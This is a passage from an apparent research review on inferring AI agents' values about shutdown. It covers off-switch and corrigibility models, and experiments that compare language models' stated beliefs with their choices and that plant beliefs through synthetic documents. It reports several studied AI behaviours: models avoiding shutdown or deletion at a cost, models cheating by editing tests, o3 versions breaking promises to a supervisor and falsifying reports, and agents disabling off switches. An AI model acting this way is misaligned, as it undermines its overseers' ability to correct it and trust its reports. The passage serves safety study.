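Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that is even slightly wrong about the transition probabilities the agent acts on may infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies, whatever environment it then uses that reward in. A wrong guess about how random the agent is only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which does not change its optimal policies.

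### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

One response is to infer the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences. Somebody who keeps crashing in a video game may be playing sensibly given a mistaken idea of its physics. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watched people perform tasks with known rewards and looked for beliefs about the game that would make their actions nearly optimal. They then used those beliefs to infer what people wanted in new tasks. The method assumes that people act nearly optimally given their beliefs, and that those beliefs stay the same across tasks.

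A single task is not enough to identify a player's beliefs, even when the reward is known. If the player is trying to fly a spacecraft to a flag, the belief that every key moves the spacecraft to the flag would explain any key the player presses. To address this, Reddy and colleagues required the same set of beliefs to explain the player's behavior across several tasks with different goals, and they sometimes assumed that the player's beliefs were close to the truth.

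In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of a user with false beliefs, but the two-stage method succeeded. A method that learned beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The team also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and the fitted model ran more slowly than the real game. When a program replaced their inputs with ones that would have the effects they apparently expected, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. Nobody knew what the players really believed, so this is indirect evidence that the fitted beliefs were accurate.

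More recent work still tends to assume either the agent's rewards or its beliefs to infer the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research from 2025 that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. This was possible because it is reasonable to assume that a player wants to win. When the rewards are unknown, the usual approach is to assume that the agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities.

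Neither assumption is safe for an AI system with a shutdown button. The analyst wants to know how much the system values a button press, and the main rival explanation for its behavior is a false belief about presses. To use Reddy and colleagues' method, the analyst would need some tasks in which the value the system places on shutdown was already known. A designer knows what reward a system received in training, but the system may have come to pursue something else.

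### When the agent may not be rational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants. They represent an agent as a reward function together with a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases and errors, including false beliefs. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. They prove it by choosing a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it is given.

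An agent that leaves its button alone could therefore be any of the following:

- an agent that wants nothing, with a planner that always produces its actual policy
- an agent that gets 1 for doing whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward
- an agent that loses 1 for doing whatever it in fact does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward

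Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favors these absurd explanations. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes a sensible explanation can also compute the agent's policy, and a little more code turns that policy into any of the three explanations above. The absurd explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be. A sensible account of a person is probably much longer, because it would have to specify, for example, why seeing an irrelevant number affects how much someone will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine.

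Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves behavior unchanged and adds very little code. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants to remain correctable from one that wants the opposite and is consistently bad at getting it. Watching the agent in more environments may not help either, because either planner can produce whatever the agent does there.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible reward or roughly rational behavior, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some such assumptions. The problem is less serious for an agent built to maximize a known formula, because its designers can read the planner from its code, which they cannot do with a large neural network.

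### Deferring to people who may know better

An agent could also leave its switch alone because it thinks people will use the switch well. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot has a plan worth U to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off. Being off is worth 0. The human knows U, and a rational human lets the plan go ahead unless U is negative.

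If π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the highest expected value the robot can get without consulting the human. Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −5 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. Waiting for a rational human is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so Δ is 1.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

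The incentive weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 1.5e, and the robot will bypass the human if e is above about 0.18. A more confident robot tolerates fewer errors. If it gives the plan a 99% chance of being good, it will bypass a human who is wrong more than about 0.5% of the time. Bypassing the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

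If the robot treats the human's decision as a random event, like lightning, waiting is never better than the best alternative. The robot is at most indifferent between the two, which the team compares to Soares and colleagues' result. The theorem also depends on the human being the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what the human wanted, and then decide for itself.

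Ryan Carey's counterexamples in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* show what can happen if the designers make a mistake. A human has one of two equally likely types, θ = 0 or θ = 1, and the robot does not know which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever the human tells it, because it expects to gain at least 2. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so the average is negative.

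Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. Forcing the robot to obey helps, because the human can ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown. This yields 1 if the robot is sound and 0 if it is faulty, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the command works, it will, and the average becomes negative again. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the sound version shut down too, so the human gains nothing.

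Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes the robot interprets evidence about the human's wishes correctly. The error would also be easy to miss, because when θ is 0, the sound robot and the faulty one both calculate that the risky action is worth 2. A record of only such cases would look the same for both.

### One record, three explanations

Suppose an agent has never touched its off switch. People will switch it off if its project would harm them, which happens 30% of the time, and disabling the switch would lower the value of its work by 1. Three kinds of agent would behave this way. The indifferent agent and the false-belief agent are as before, and both value their work at 10. The *deferential agent* cares about what the project does for people. It thinks the project has a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 to them and a 0.3 chance of being worth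 −5, and it knows that people can tell which is true.

The table shows what each agent does in the original environment and after four separate changes. The numbers in brackets are the expected utilities of leaving the switch alone and of disabling it.

| Environment | Indifferent | False belief | Deferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | leaves it (10, 9) | leaves it (10, 9) | leaves it (7, 4.5) |
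| The agent learns that the chance of a press is 0.3 | leaves it (10, 9) | disables it (7, 9) | leaves it (7, 4.5) |
| A random timer replaces the people, with the same chance | leaves it (10, 9) | leaves it (10, 9) | disables it (3.85, 4.5) |
| Removing the switch now adds 0.1 to the work | disables it (10, 10.1) | disables it (10, 10.1) | leaves it (7, 5.6) |
| The agent learns the project is good, but people press by mistake 20% of the time | leaves it (10, 9) | leaves it (10, 9) | disables it (8, 9) |

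In the third and fifth rows, the false-belief agent still expects no press. The deferential agent disables the timer because a random press carries no information about the project, so waiting would give up 30% of an expected benefit of 5.5 and gain nothing. Unlike an indifferent agent, the deferential agent will keep a switch that interferes with its work, but it loses its reason to do so once it thinks it knows what people want.

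If these are the only three possibilities, the second and third rows are enough to tell them apart. Telling the agent the true chance of a press reveals the false belief, unless the agent is too dogmatic to accept that figure, and installing the timer reveals the deference. The original record also does not show whether the agent would obey a press. *Human Control* distinguishes an agent that obeys every shutdown request it receives from one that would obey if somebody intervened to make a request. If nobody has ever pressed the switch, every agent meets the first standard.

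### Copying behavior and predicting it

A learner can reproduce an agent's behavior perfectly without knowing which explanation of it is right. Skalse and Abate show that for a slightly random agent, if the learner's model of how the agent chooses is correct, every reward that fits the data ranks policies in that environment the same way the true reward does. Testing the learner on more records from the same environment therefore cannot reveal the remaining ambiguity. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of models that extrapolate from past behavior. Lucas argued that people's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a change in economic policy can alter the patterns these models rely on.

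For example, suppose the analyst who assumed correct beliefs settles on a value of 8 for shutting down. This fits the original record, because leaving the switch alone is worth 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 and disabling it is worth 9. The analyst would expect the agent to leave the switch alone after learning the chance of a press, but the false-belief agent would then disable it. Now suppose the work becomes twice as valuable, worth 20 with the switch and 18 without it. The analyst calculates that leaving the switch alone is worth 14 + 2.4 = 16.4, which is less than 18, and expects the agent to disable it. The indifferent agent would leave it alone, because its compensation rises with the value of the work.

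Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent in two environments is enough to determine its reward up to a constant, provided the reward is the same in both and the agent's actions have sufficiently different effects in each. In the earlier table of three rewards, an analyst who learned that the average was 7 when the chance of a press was 0.3 and 4 when it was 0.6 could conclude that the agent gets 10 without a press and 0 with one. Watching an expert in a new environment can take substantial resources, so *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides algorithms for choosing which environment to try next, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need.

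These results still assume that the agent knows how each environment works. Suppose the analyst measures how much the agent values leaving the switch alone by offering it guaranteed rewards instead. The indifferent agent and the false-belief agent would both value it at 10, whether the chance of a press was 0.3 or 0.6. Writing x for the reward without a press and y for the reward with one, the analyst would solve

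0.7x + 0.3y = 10

0.4x + 0.6y = 10

and find that x and y are both 10. The analyst would conclude that both agents value being shut down exactly as much as finishing their work. For the false-belief agent this is wrong, since shutting down is worth 0 to it. For the indifferent agent it is true only while the work is worth 10. Adding more environments that differed only in the actual chance of a press would give the same answer every time.

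Skalse and colleagues also studied comparisons between pairs of recorded episodes, which could provide data that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about the switch. Each recording shows everything that happened, including any press, so the agent doesn't have to estimate how likely a press was. They prove that if the agent can compare recorded stretches of any length, and makes mistakes more often when two stretches are close in value, its answers determine the reward for every step possible in the environment. But an AI system's answers would be useful only if they reflected the values it acts on.

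An observer may not need to settle on one explanation to make a safe prediction. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what can be guaranteed about an agent's conduct in a changed environment, given the different models of the world that are consistent with its behavior. If disabling the switch lowered the value of the work by 4 instead of 1, all three agents would leave the switch alone, both after learning the chance of a press and if a timer replaced the people. The observer could predict this without knowing which agent it was observing.

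## Experiments that compare language models' stated beliefs with their choices

Researchers can ask a language model how likely it thinks an event is, which its choices alone cannot reveal. If the model acts on the probability it states, researchers can then infer its values from its choices. Economists distrust such answers from people because paying for accuracy can give them a reason to misreport, as it did with the paralyzed man's wife, and because asking people what they believe can change what they do next. But a language model can start each conversation with no memory of the last, so an experimenter can ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, repeat this hundreds of times, and check whether the decisions are consistent with the stated probabilities.

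### Testing a stated belief without knowing the values

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In separate conversations, they gave the models the same descriptions and asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases each. The team tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, all from 2025, and ran GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning.

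Studies of people's beliefs usually assume something about what the subjects want, such as more money. Yamin and colleagues thought this hard to justify for a language model, so they assumed only that it tends to choose what is better by its own standards. Formally, it sets the probability q(a) of each action a so as to maximize

Σ q(a) × EU(a) − C(q)

where EU(a) is the action's expected utility and C is a penalty that can keep the model from always taking the best action. Different penalties can represent random error or a habit of sticking to a default policy.

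This assumption has two testable consequences. One is that, given the model's stated belief, its action should carry no further information about the true state. Checking this is called the *conditional-independence test*. Suppose a model states a 20% chance of illness for each patient in a large group. If that is its real belief, each action has the same expected utility for every patient, so any differences in how it treats them are due to chance. Suppose it then diagnoses a third of them as ill, and 30% of those turn out to be ill, compared with 15% of the rest. Its diagnoses contain information that its stated 20% left out, so it did not act on a belief of 20%.

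An agent that stated random numbers and acted at random would pass, so the team also used a *monotonicity test*. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift toward actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. The team did not know what each action was worth to the model, so they looked for a set of values under which the choices always shifted in this direction. A model fails only if no such values exist.

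All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but most of the failures were modest. The team measured the size of each failure by how much a prediction of illness from the model's stated probability improved when they added the model's action. On average, adding the action reduced the prediction's squared error by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama. The average reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16%, and smallest for fever, at 2%. On the monotonicity test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with choices that sometimes stayed the same as the stated risk rose, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

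Tsakas's proxy method relies on the wife's beliefs about the drug averaging out correctly over the two outcomes for her husband. The team also tested whether language models' beliefs average out in this way, by asking for the chance of illness with and without an extra fact about the patient, and for the chance of that fact. The answers often failed to average out, and the errors were considerably larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies. An experimenter who used a proxy to infer a language model's belief about a button press could therefore get a wrong answer even if the model reported every belief honestly.

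### Why values may not depend on the evidence

Yamin and colleagues let the utility of an action depend on the true state but not on the patient's description. Without this restriction, no model could fail the tests. An analyst could give the model a utility of 1 for whatever it does on seeing each description and 0 for anything else. This would explain any set of diagnoses, whatever probabilities the model stated and even if it had no beliefs about illness. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same construction.

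The restriction also settles by definition whether a model's choices reflect its beliefs or its values, which cannot be determined from the data. Suppose a model states a 20% chance of illness for both an older and a younger patient, but is readier to diagnose the older one. It may think illness is more likely in older patients than it states, or it may think that missing an illness is worse at that age. If older patients with a stated 20% are ill more often, the model fails the conditional-independence test in either case. The team counts any part of the model's decision-making that carries information about illness as belief. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, but it means that failing the test does not prove the model hid or misstated what it thought.

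The restriction still allows utility to depend on the state. The wife's bets satisfy it, since a dollar is worth more to her if her husband recovers, whatever his scan shows. The theorem says that choices fix only the product of probability and value, and the tests therefore leave much of that ambiguity unresolved. If a model always states half the odds it acts on, patients who would have shared a stated probability had it told the truth still share one, and their order from least to most likely is the same. Both tests therefore give the same results as they would if the model told the truth. With two states, this holds for any misstatement that preserves the order and gives different beliefs different stated probabilities. The tests can show that a stated probability leaves out something the model knows, but not that it is too high or too low.

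Yamin and colleagues write that when a model passes the test, the result is closer to a failure to refute its stated belief than to proof that it holds that belief. A sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

An experimenter can check the level of a stated probability by specifying the payoffs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models for 16 outputs on each of 500 cases in three domains. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Three of the outputs were judgments of probability and 13 were decisions. Twelve of the decisions came in sets of three that presented the same problem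 in different words:

| Framing | Instruction about kidney disease | Screen or accept if |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the chance of disease is at least 20% | p ≥ 0.2 |
| Error cost | Missing a case is 4 times as costly as screening a healthy patient | 4p > 1 − p |
| Bet | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | 4p − (1 − p) > 0 |

The cutoff is a probability of 20% in all three conditions. Replacing 4 with 2, 9 or 19 changes it to 33.3%, 10% or 5%.

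Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 outputs. They required the chance of each positive decision to rise with this number, but estimated from the data where the model switched from no to yes. Because this method did not assume that the model followed the stated payoffs, they could test whether it did.

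They tested this by inferring the number from a model's probability judgments and using it to predict the model's decisions on new cases, then doing the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95, meaning they put roughly that share of pairs of cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference. For the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability was enough to achieve over 90% of the predictive performance above chance.

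Weaker models' cutoffs often changed with the wording. Many of these models needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing, though Smolin and Wilder note that this could reflect dislike of risk rather than incoherence. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models, and the cutoffs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra were close to the instructed ones. This is better evidence about the level of a stated belief than Yamin and colleagues' tests provide. If a model stated half its real odds but followed the payoffs, it would switch at the wrong stated probability. The error would go unnoticed only if the model also misapplied the payoffs by just enough to offset it.

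A drawback of separate conversations is that a model that reasons afresh before acting may act on a different belief from the one it stated earlier, without any dishonesty. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers came from which passage the model had written.

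### Applying the payoffs

Small models often make choices that don't match their stated probabilities, even when both appear in the same response. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with up to 12 billion parameters on cases from 20 datasets. In one case, a student had failed every first-year course, and the model had to decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout cost 1,000, so the model should have offered support if it put the chance of dropping out above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

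The team assumed that only these costs mattered to the decision. Each stated belief then had exactly one correct action, so they could distinguish the error of changing a belief because the stakes changed from the error of choosing an action that does not follow from the belief. When the models were asked for an immediate answer, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the belief they stated in the same response. Their stated probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 when payoffs appeared, beyond what random variation would explain, although the evidence was the same.

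Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues then trained the models on examples that paired each model's own earlier belief with the action that followed from it. This reduced both errors, including in domains absent from the training. When they trained the three largest models, excluding the smaller Gemma ones, to work through the calculation, misapplied payoffs fell below 2% in familiar framings, but the models had more trouble with unfamiliar kinds of payoff. Such training could make a model's bets on a button press easier to interpret, but it teaches the model to apply values someone else supplies rather than to reveal its own.

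*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead took stated beliefs as given and used the medical decisions to infer values. If a model switches from ruling out an illness to diagnosing it at a stated probability of 20%, this implies that it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If its real belief at that point were 33.3%, the ratio would be only two. The team found that random errors in the stated beliefs made little difference to their results, but a consistent misstatement would distort the inferred values in this way.

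The inferred penalties matched 61% to 82% of the models' decisions, while the penalties the models gave when asked matched 24% to 60%. Telling a model which penalties to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, but some moved too far and others moved the wrong way. Models given the correct probability deferred less, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty, so the information changed more than their beliefs. This complicates the suggestion that an experimenter could expose an agent's false belief by telling it the true chance of a press, because doing so might also change how the agent weighs the outcomes.

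### Knowing about the wall and walking into it

A model may also state a correct belief that does not guide its action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b move through a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model could see the whole map at every step. In separate queries, the team asked it questions such as whether the square to its left was a wall. On a set of 33 positions associated with failures, it answered 94% of the wall questions correctly. In three cases that the team examined closely, the model had chosen to move in a direction that it correctly reported was blocked.

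The team also interrupted the model's reasoning to ask for its preferred move and its beliefs about the map. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of six reports about its current situation went from right to wrong or wrong to right in only 14 of those changes. All six reports remained correct in 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one.

Calling these moves mistakes requires an assumption about the model's goal. Walking into a wall leaves the model where it is, which would be sensible if its goal were to stay there. The task provides a goal and a known best route, so the researchers could identify bad moves without inferring the model's values. When they did infer values, they used the model's moves, so a habitual error could look like a preference. Those values predicted 45% of its moves in new situations when it reasoned first and 29% when it did not. Random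 guessing among four directions would predict 25%. The reports also came from separate runs, and Okcu and colleagues caution that the model may not have used the same information when choosing its move.

An agent with a shutdown button could have the same gap between its stated beliefs and its choices. It might correctly say that the button has a 30% chance of being pressed, and leave the button alone because that belief doesn't affect its decision. It would then appear indifferent to shutdown even though it isn't.

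### When the bet is about the model's own shutdown

Supplied payoffs work well for a diagnosis because the patient's illness presumably has no consequences for the model beyond those in the prompt. A button press, however, affects the model itself. If the model cares about that, its own values may change the problem in two ways.

Points may be worth less to a model after a shutdown. Suppose it is offered a bet that wins 4 points if the shutdown button is pressed and loses 1 if not. If points are worth the same in both cases, it should accept when the chance of a press is above 20%. If they are worth only a quarter as much after a press, it should accept only when the chance is above 50%. An indifferent agent, which ignores winnings after a press, would refuse whenever it thought the button might not be pressed.

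The other arises when the model can influence the button. Suppose the chance of a press is 0.3, the prompt sets the loss from a press at 2 points, and the model can give up 1 point to prevent it. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so the model should leave the button alone. If it privately counts shutdown as another 5 points lost, the expected loss is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 and it should prevent the press. That private loss would not affect an ordinary bet on the press, because the model would suffer it whether or not it accepted the bet.

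An experiment could combine these methods as follows:

1. Write several hundred cases with varying evidence about whether operators will press a shutdown button. In half of them the button controls the model, and in the other half the same evidence concerns an unrelated program.
2. In fresh conversations, ask for the chance of a press without mentioning any choices or payoffs.
3. In other conversations, offer Smolin and Wilder's three kinds of decision about the press.
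4. Finally, let the model press the button, leave it alone or prevent a press, the three options in the setting that Thorstad takes from Thornley, and vary how much it must give up to interfere.

The cases about the unrelated program would show whether the model's stated probabilities guide its choices when its own shutdown is not at stake. The value of the model's work should stay the same across the cases, because an indifferent agent's compensation changes with that value, and this change would break Yamin and colleagues' restriction on utility. Changing the evidence is also safer than announcing a probability, given how announced probabilities affected the medical decisions.

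Suppose the model's work is worth 10, shutdown is worth 0, and the evidence supports a 0.1 chance of a press in some cases and 0.3 in others. The last step would give these results if preventing a press were certain to work:

| Agent | Stated chance of a press | Most it would give up to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility, honest | 0.1, then 0.3 | 1, then 3 |
| Normal utility, understates the chance tenfold | 0.01, then 0.03 | 1, then 3 |
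| Indifferent, honest | 0.1, then 0.3 | 0 in both cases |
| False belief, honest | 0 in both cases | 0 in both cases |

The last two agents can be distinguished only by their statements. Both always leave the button alone, so their choices about it cannot verify those statements, and both would pass the conditional-independence test whatever they stated. A false-belief agent that had learned to repeat its developers' figure of 0.3 would look just like the indifferent one. If an agent's bets on the unrelated program matched its stated probabilities, its statements would be more credible in general, but it might still have an isolated false belief about its own button.

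The experimenter would also need to choose the payoffs and setting carefully. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) found that many language models maximized the expected payoff in small-stakes lotteries designed for people. Larger stakes revealed differences between models that did not appear with small ones. An audience may also affect the results. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the confidence that models expressed in public bets differed from the numerical estimates in their private reasoning about 20% of the time, more often than in the other conditions.

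No published study seems to have compared a model's stated chance that its shutdown button will be pressed with choices that affect its own shutdown. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Beyond Mimicry*. They told eight models to maximize their points and asked them to choose 1, 2 or 3, earning that many points. Choosing 3 also led to a shutdown, whose length the prompt rated on a scale from 0 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually gave up points to avoid even a short shutdown, while Claude Opus 4.1 never did. Telling Gemini that this was the final round hardly changed its choices, so it was probably not just protecting its chance to earn more points later. Some models' choices therefore depended on more than points, even though the models were told to maximize them.

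Another version replaced the shutdown with a chance that the model's weights would be deleted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the 3 points when the stated chance was 40% but not when it was 50%. If it believed those figures and gave up one point to avoid the risk, it treated deletion as a loss of between 2 and 2.5 points. But the researchers could not delete it, and they did not ask how likely it thought deletion was. If it thought the real chance was a tenth of the stated one, the same choices would imply a loss of between 20 and 25 points.

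## Experiments that change what a model believes

Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices about its own deletion were hard to interpret because nobody knew whether it believed the probabilities stated in the prompt. An experimenter who could change a model's beliefs without changing its values would have less need to know what it believed at the start, because any resulting change in behavior would be evidence of what it values. For example, a driver who slows down on learning that a road has speed cameras minds being fined, while one who was already driving slowly to protect pedestrians has no reason to change speed.

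Researchers change what a model believes mainly through *synthetic document finetuning*. They have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages, memos and other documents that treat some claim as true. They then train another model on these documents until it behaves as if it believed the claim.

### Pleasing the grader or the developer

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applied the technique to a problem much like the shutdown problem. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* often scores a model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The team calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs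 about what the grader rewards.

Changing one belief is not enough to show whether a model wants to please its grader. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, to ordinary loops. If it starts writing comprehensions, it may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In an early trial, the team took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

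The team therefore trained two copies of the same model on documents in which two authorities had conflicting preferences. One copy learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants loops, and the other learned the reverse. The team then subtracted the second copy's rate of comprehensions from the first's, so a positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each authority. The documents described what the authorities wanted but did not show AI models acting on it, because a model might just imitate that behavior.

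Swapping the authorities between the two copies cancels the effect of any taste the model already has. Suppose the model prefers comprehensions by an amount t, apart from what either authority wants, and values pleasing the grader at g and pleasing the leadership at d. Comprehensions are then better than loops by t + g − d for the first copy and by t − g + d for the second. Subtracting the second from the first cancels t and leaves 2(g − d). For a slightly random agent of the kind that inverse reinforcement learning assumes, this difference is proportional to the gap between the copies in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds of writing a comprehension. The team reports many of its results in log-odds because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

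This calculation assumes that both copies fully believe their documents. If each copy gives a 25% chance to the opposite arrangement, the difference falls by half, to g − d. A model with this weaker belief that cared twice as much about the grader's wishes relative to the leadership's would show the same difference as a model that fully believed its documents. The difference is therefore still a product of belief and value, and the experiment can separate them only if the experimenter also knows how far the documents moved the belief.

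### Results

To test the method on models with known aims, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favored the authority each model was trained to please. With comprehensions and loops, for example, the grader-pleasing model sided with the grader against users by 81 percentage points.

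On three other kinds of coding task, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader instead of users. The team attributes this more to the model's training than to the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b had leaned further toward the grader on every task. The method detected that training had moved the model toward users, even on tasks where the model still leaned toward the grader.

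The AI safety organization Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the gap rose from 2 to 15. This fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the cheating more strongly than Kimi K2.5 had.

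The team then studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at four stages of a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest versions, while the gaps between other authorities changed much less.

In another experiment, the model needed a tool to finish a task, but it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

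| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change in belief roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's by about 70. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. Someone who saw only the late copy that kept its promise 91% of the time might have called it honest.

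### Why the beliefs were not in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues had two reasons for using documents to convey the grader's preference, even though stating it in the prompt would take much less work. Many of the claims are implausible, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on loops, so a model probably wouldn't believe them if it read them in a prompt. A capable model might also recognize a claim in the prompt as part of a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

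When the team tried prompts, the o3 versions often ignored the stated preferences unless told to think about them. Both early and late versions favored the grader, but the gap did not grow over training as it had with documents. The team treats this as a failure of the prompts, partly because it expected reward-seeking to grow. But the team was also testing that expectation, so the disagreement between the two methods does not by itself show which one is right.

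Separate evidence suggests that models doubt false claims in prompts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) gave false facts to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Words such as "false" and "wrong" featured strongly in a readout of its internal activity. On simple questions, it acted on such a fact without citing the prompt only 9% of the time. After they trained it on documents about 10,000 other facts, with each document preceded by its fact, that rate rose to 86% for facts not included in the training.

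### What else the documents might change

After finetuning, both copies of the early o3 version broke their promises less often than the original model had. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. A shared effect cancels out of the gap between the copies, as t does, but it makes each copy's percentage an unreliable measure of the original model's honesty.

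A change in g would not cancel out. If training on thousands of documents about graders made a model care more about graders, both copies would care more and the gap between them would widen. This is unlikely to explain why the gap grew across o3's training, because the team used the same documents at every stage, but it could distort the size of any one gap. The team did not compare the models broadly on unrelated tasks before and after finetuning.

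Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, looked harder for such side effects. They used documents to make models more confident that nobody was overseeing them, and then watched for misconduct. For one of their models they ran four controls:

- They gave the same training to a model that they did not expect to misbehave.
- They looked for more misconduct on unrelated tests.
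- They trained on unrelated documents.
- They checked whether the model's reasoning appealed to honesty less often than before.

They concluded that a changed inclination to misbehave explained at most a minority of the effect, though they could not rule it out.

A belief's tone can affect a model's behavior as well as its content. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models trained to believe they were worthless became less likely to state a need of their own, as predicted. But models' confidence and readiness to give up on hard problems depended on whether the belief was positive or negative, regardless of its specific content. Training a model on documents about frequent shutdowns might likewise change its conduct by making it gloomier.

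A model might also act on documents without believing them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that obviously synthetic text still considerably influences models. The paper suggests this may be because a model imitating others that have trained on such text would act on it whatever it thought of the text's purpose.

### How deep a trained-in belief goes

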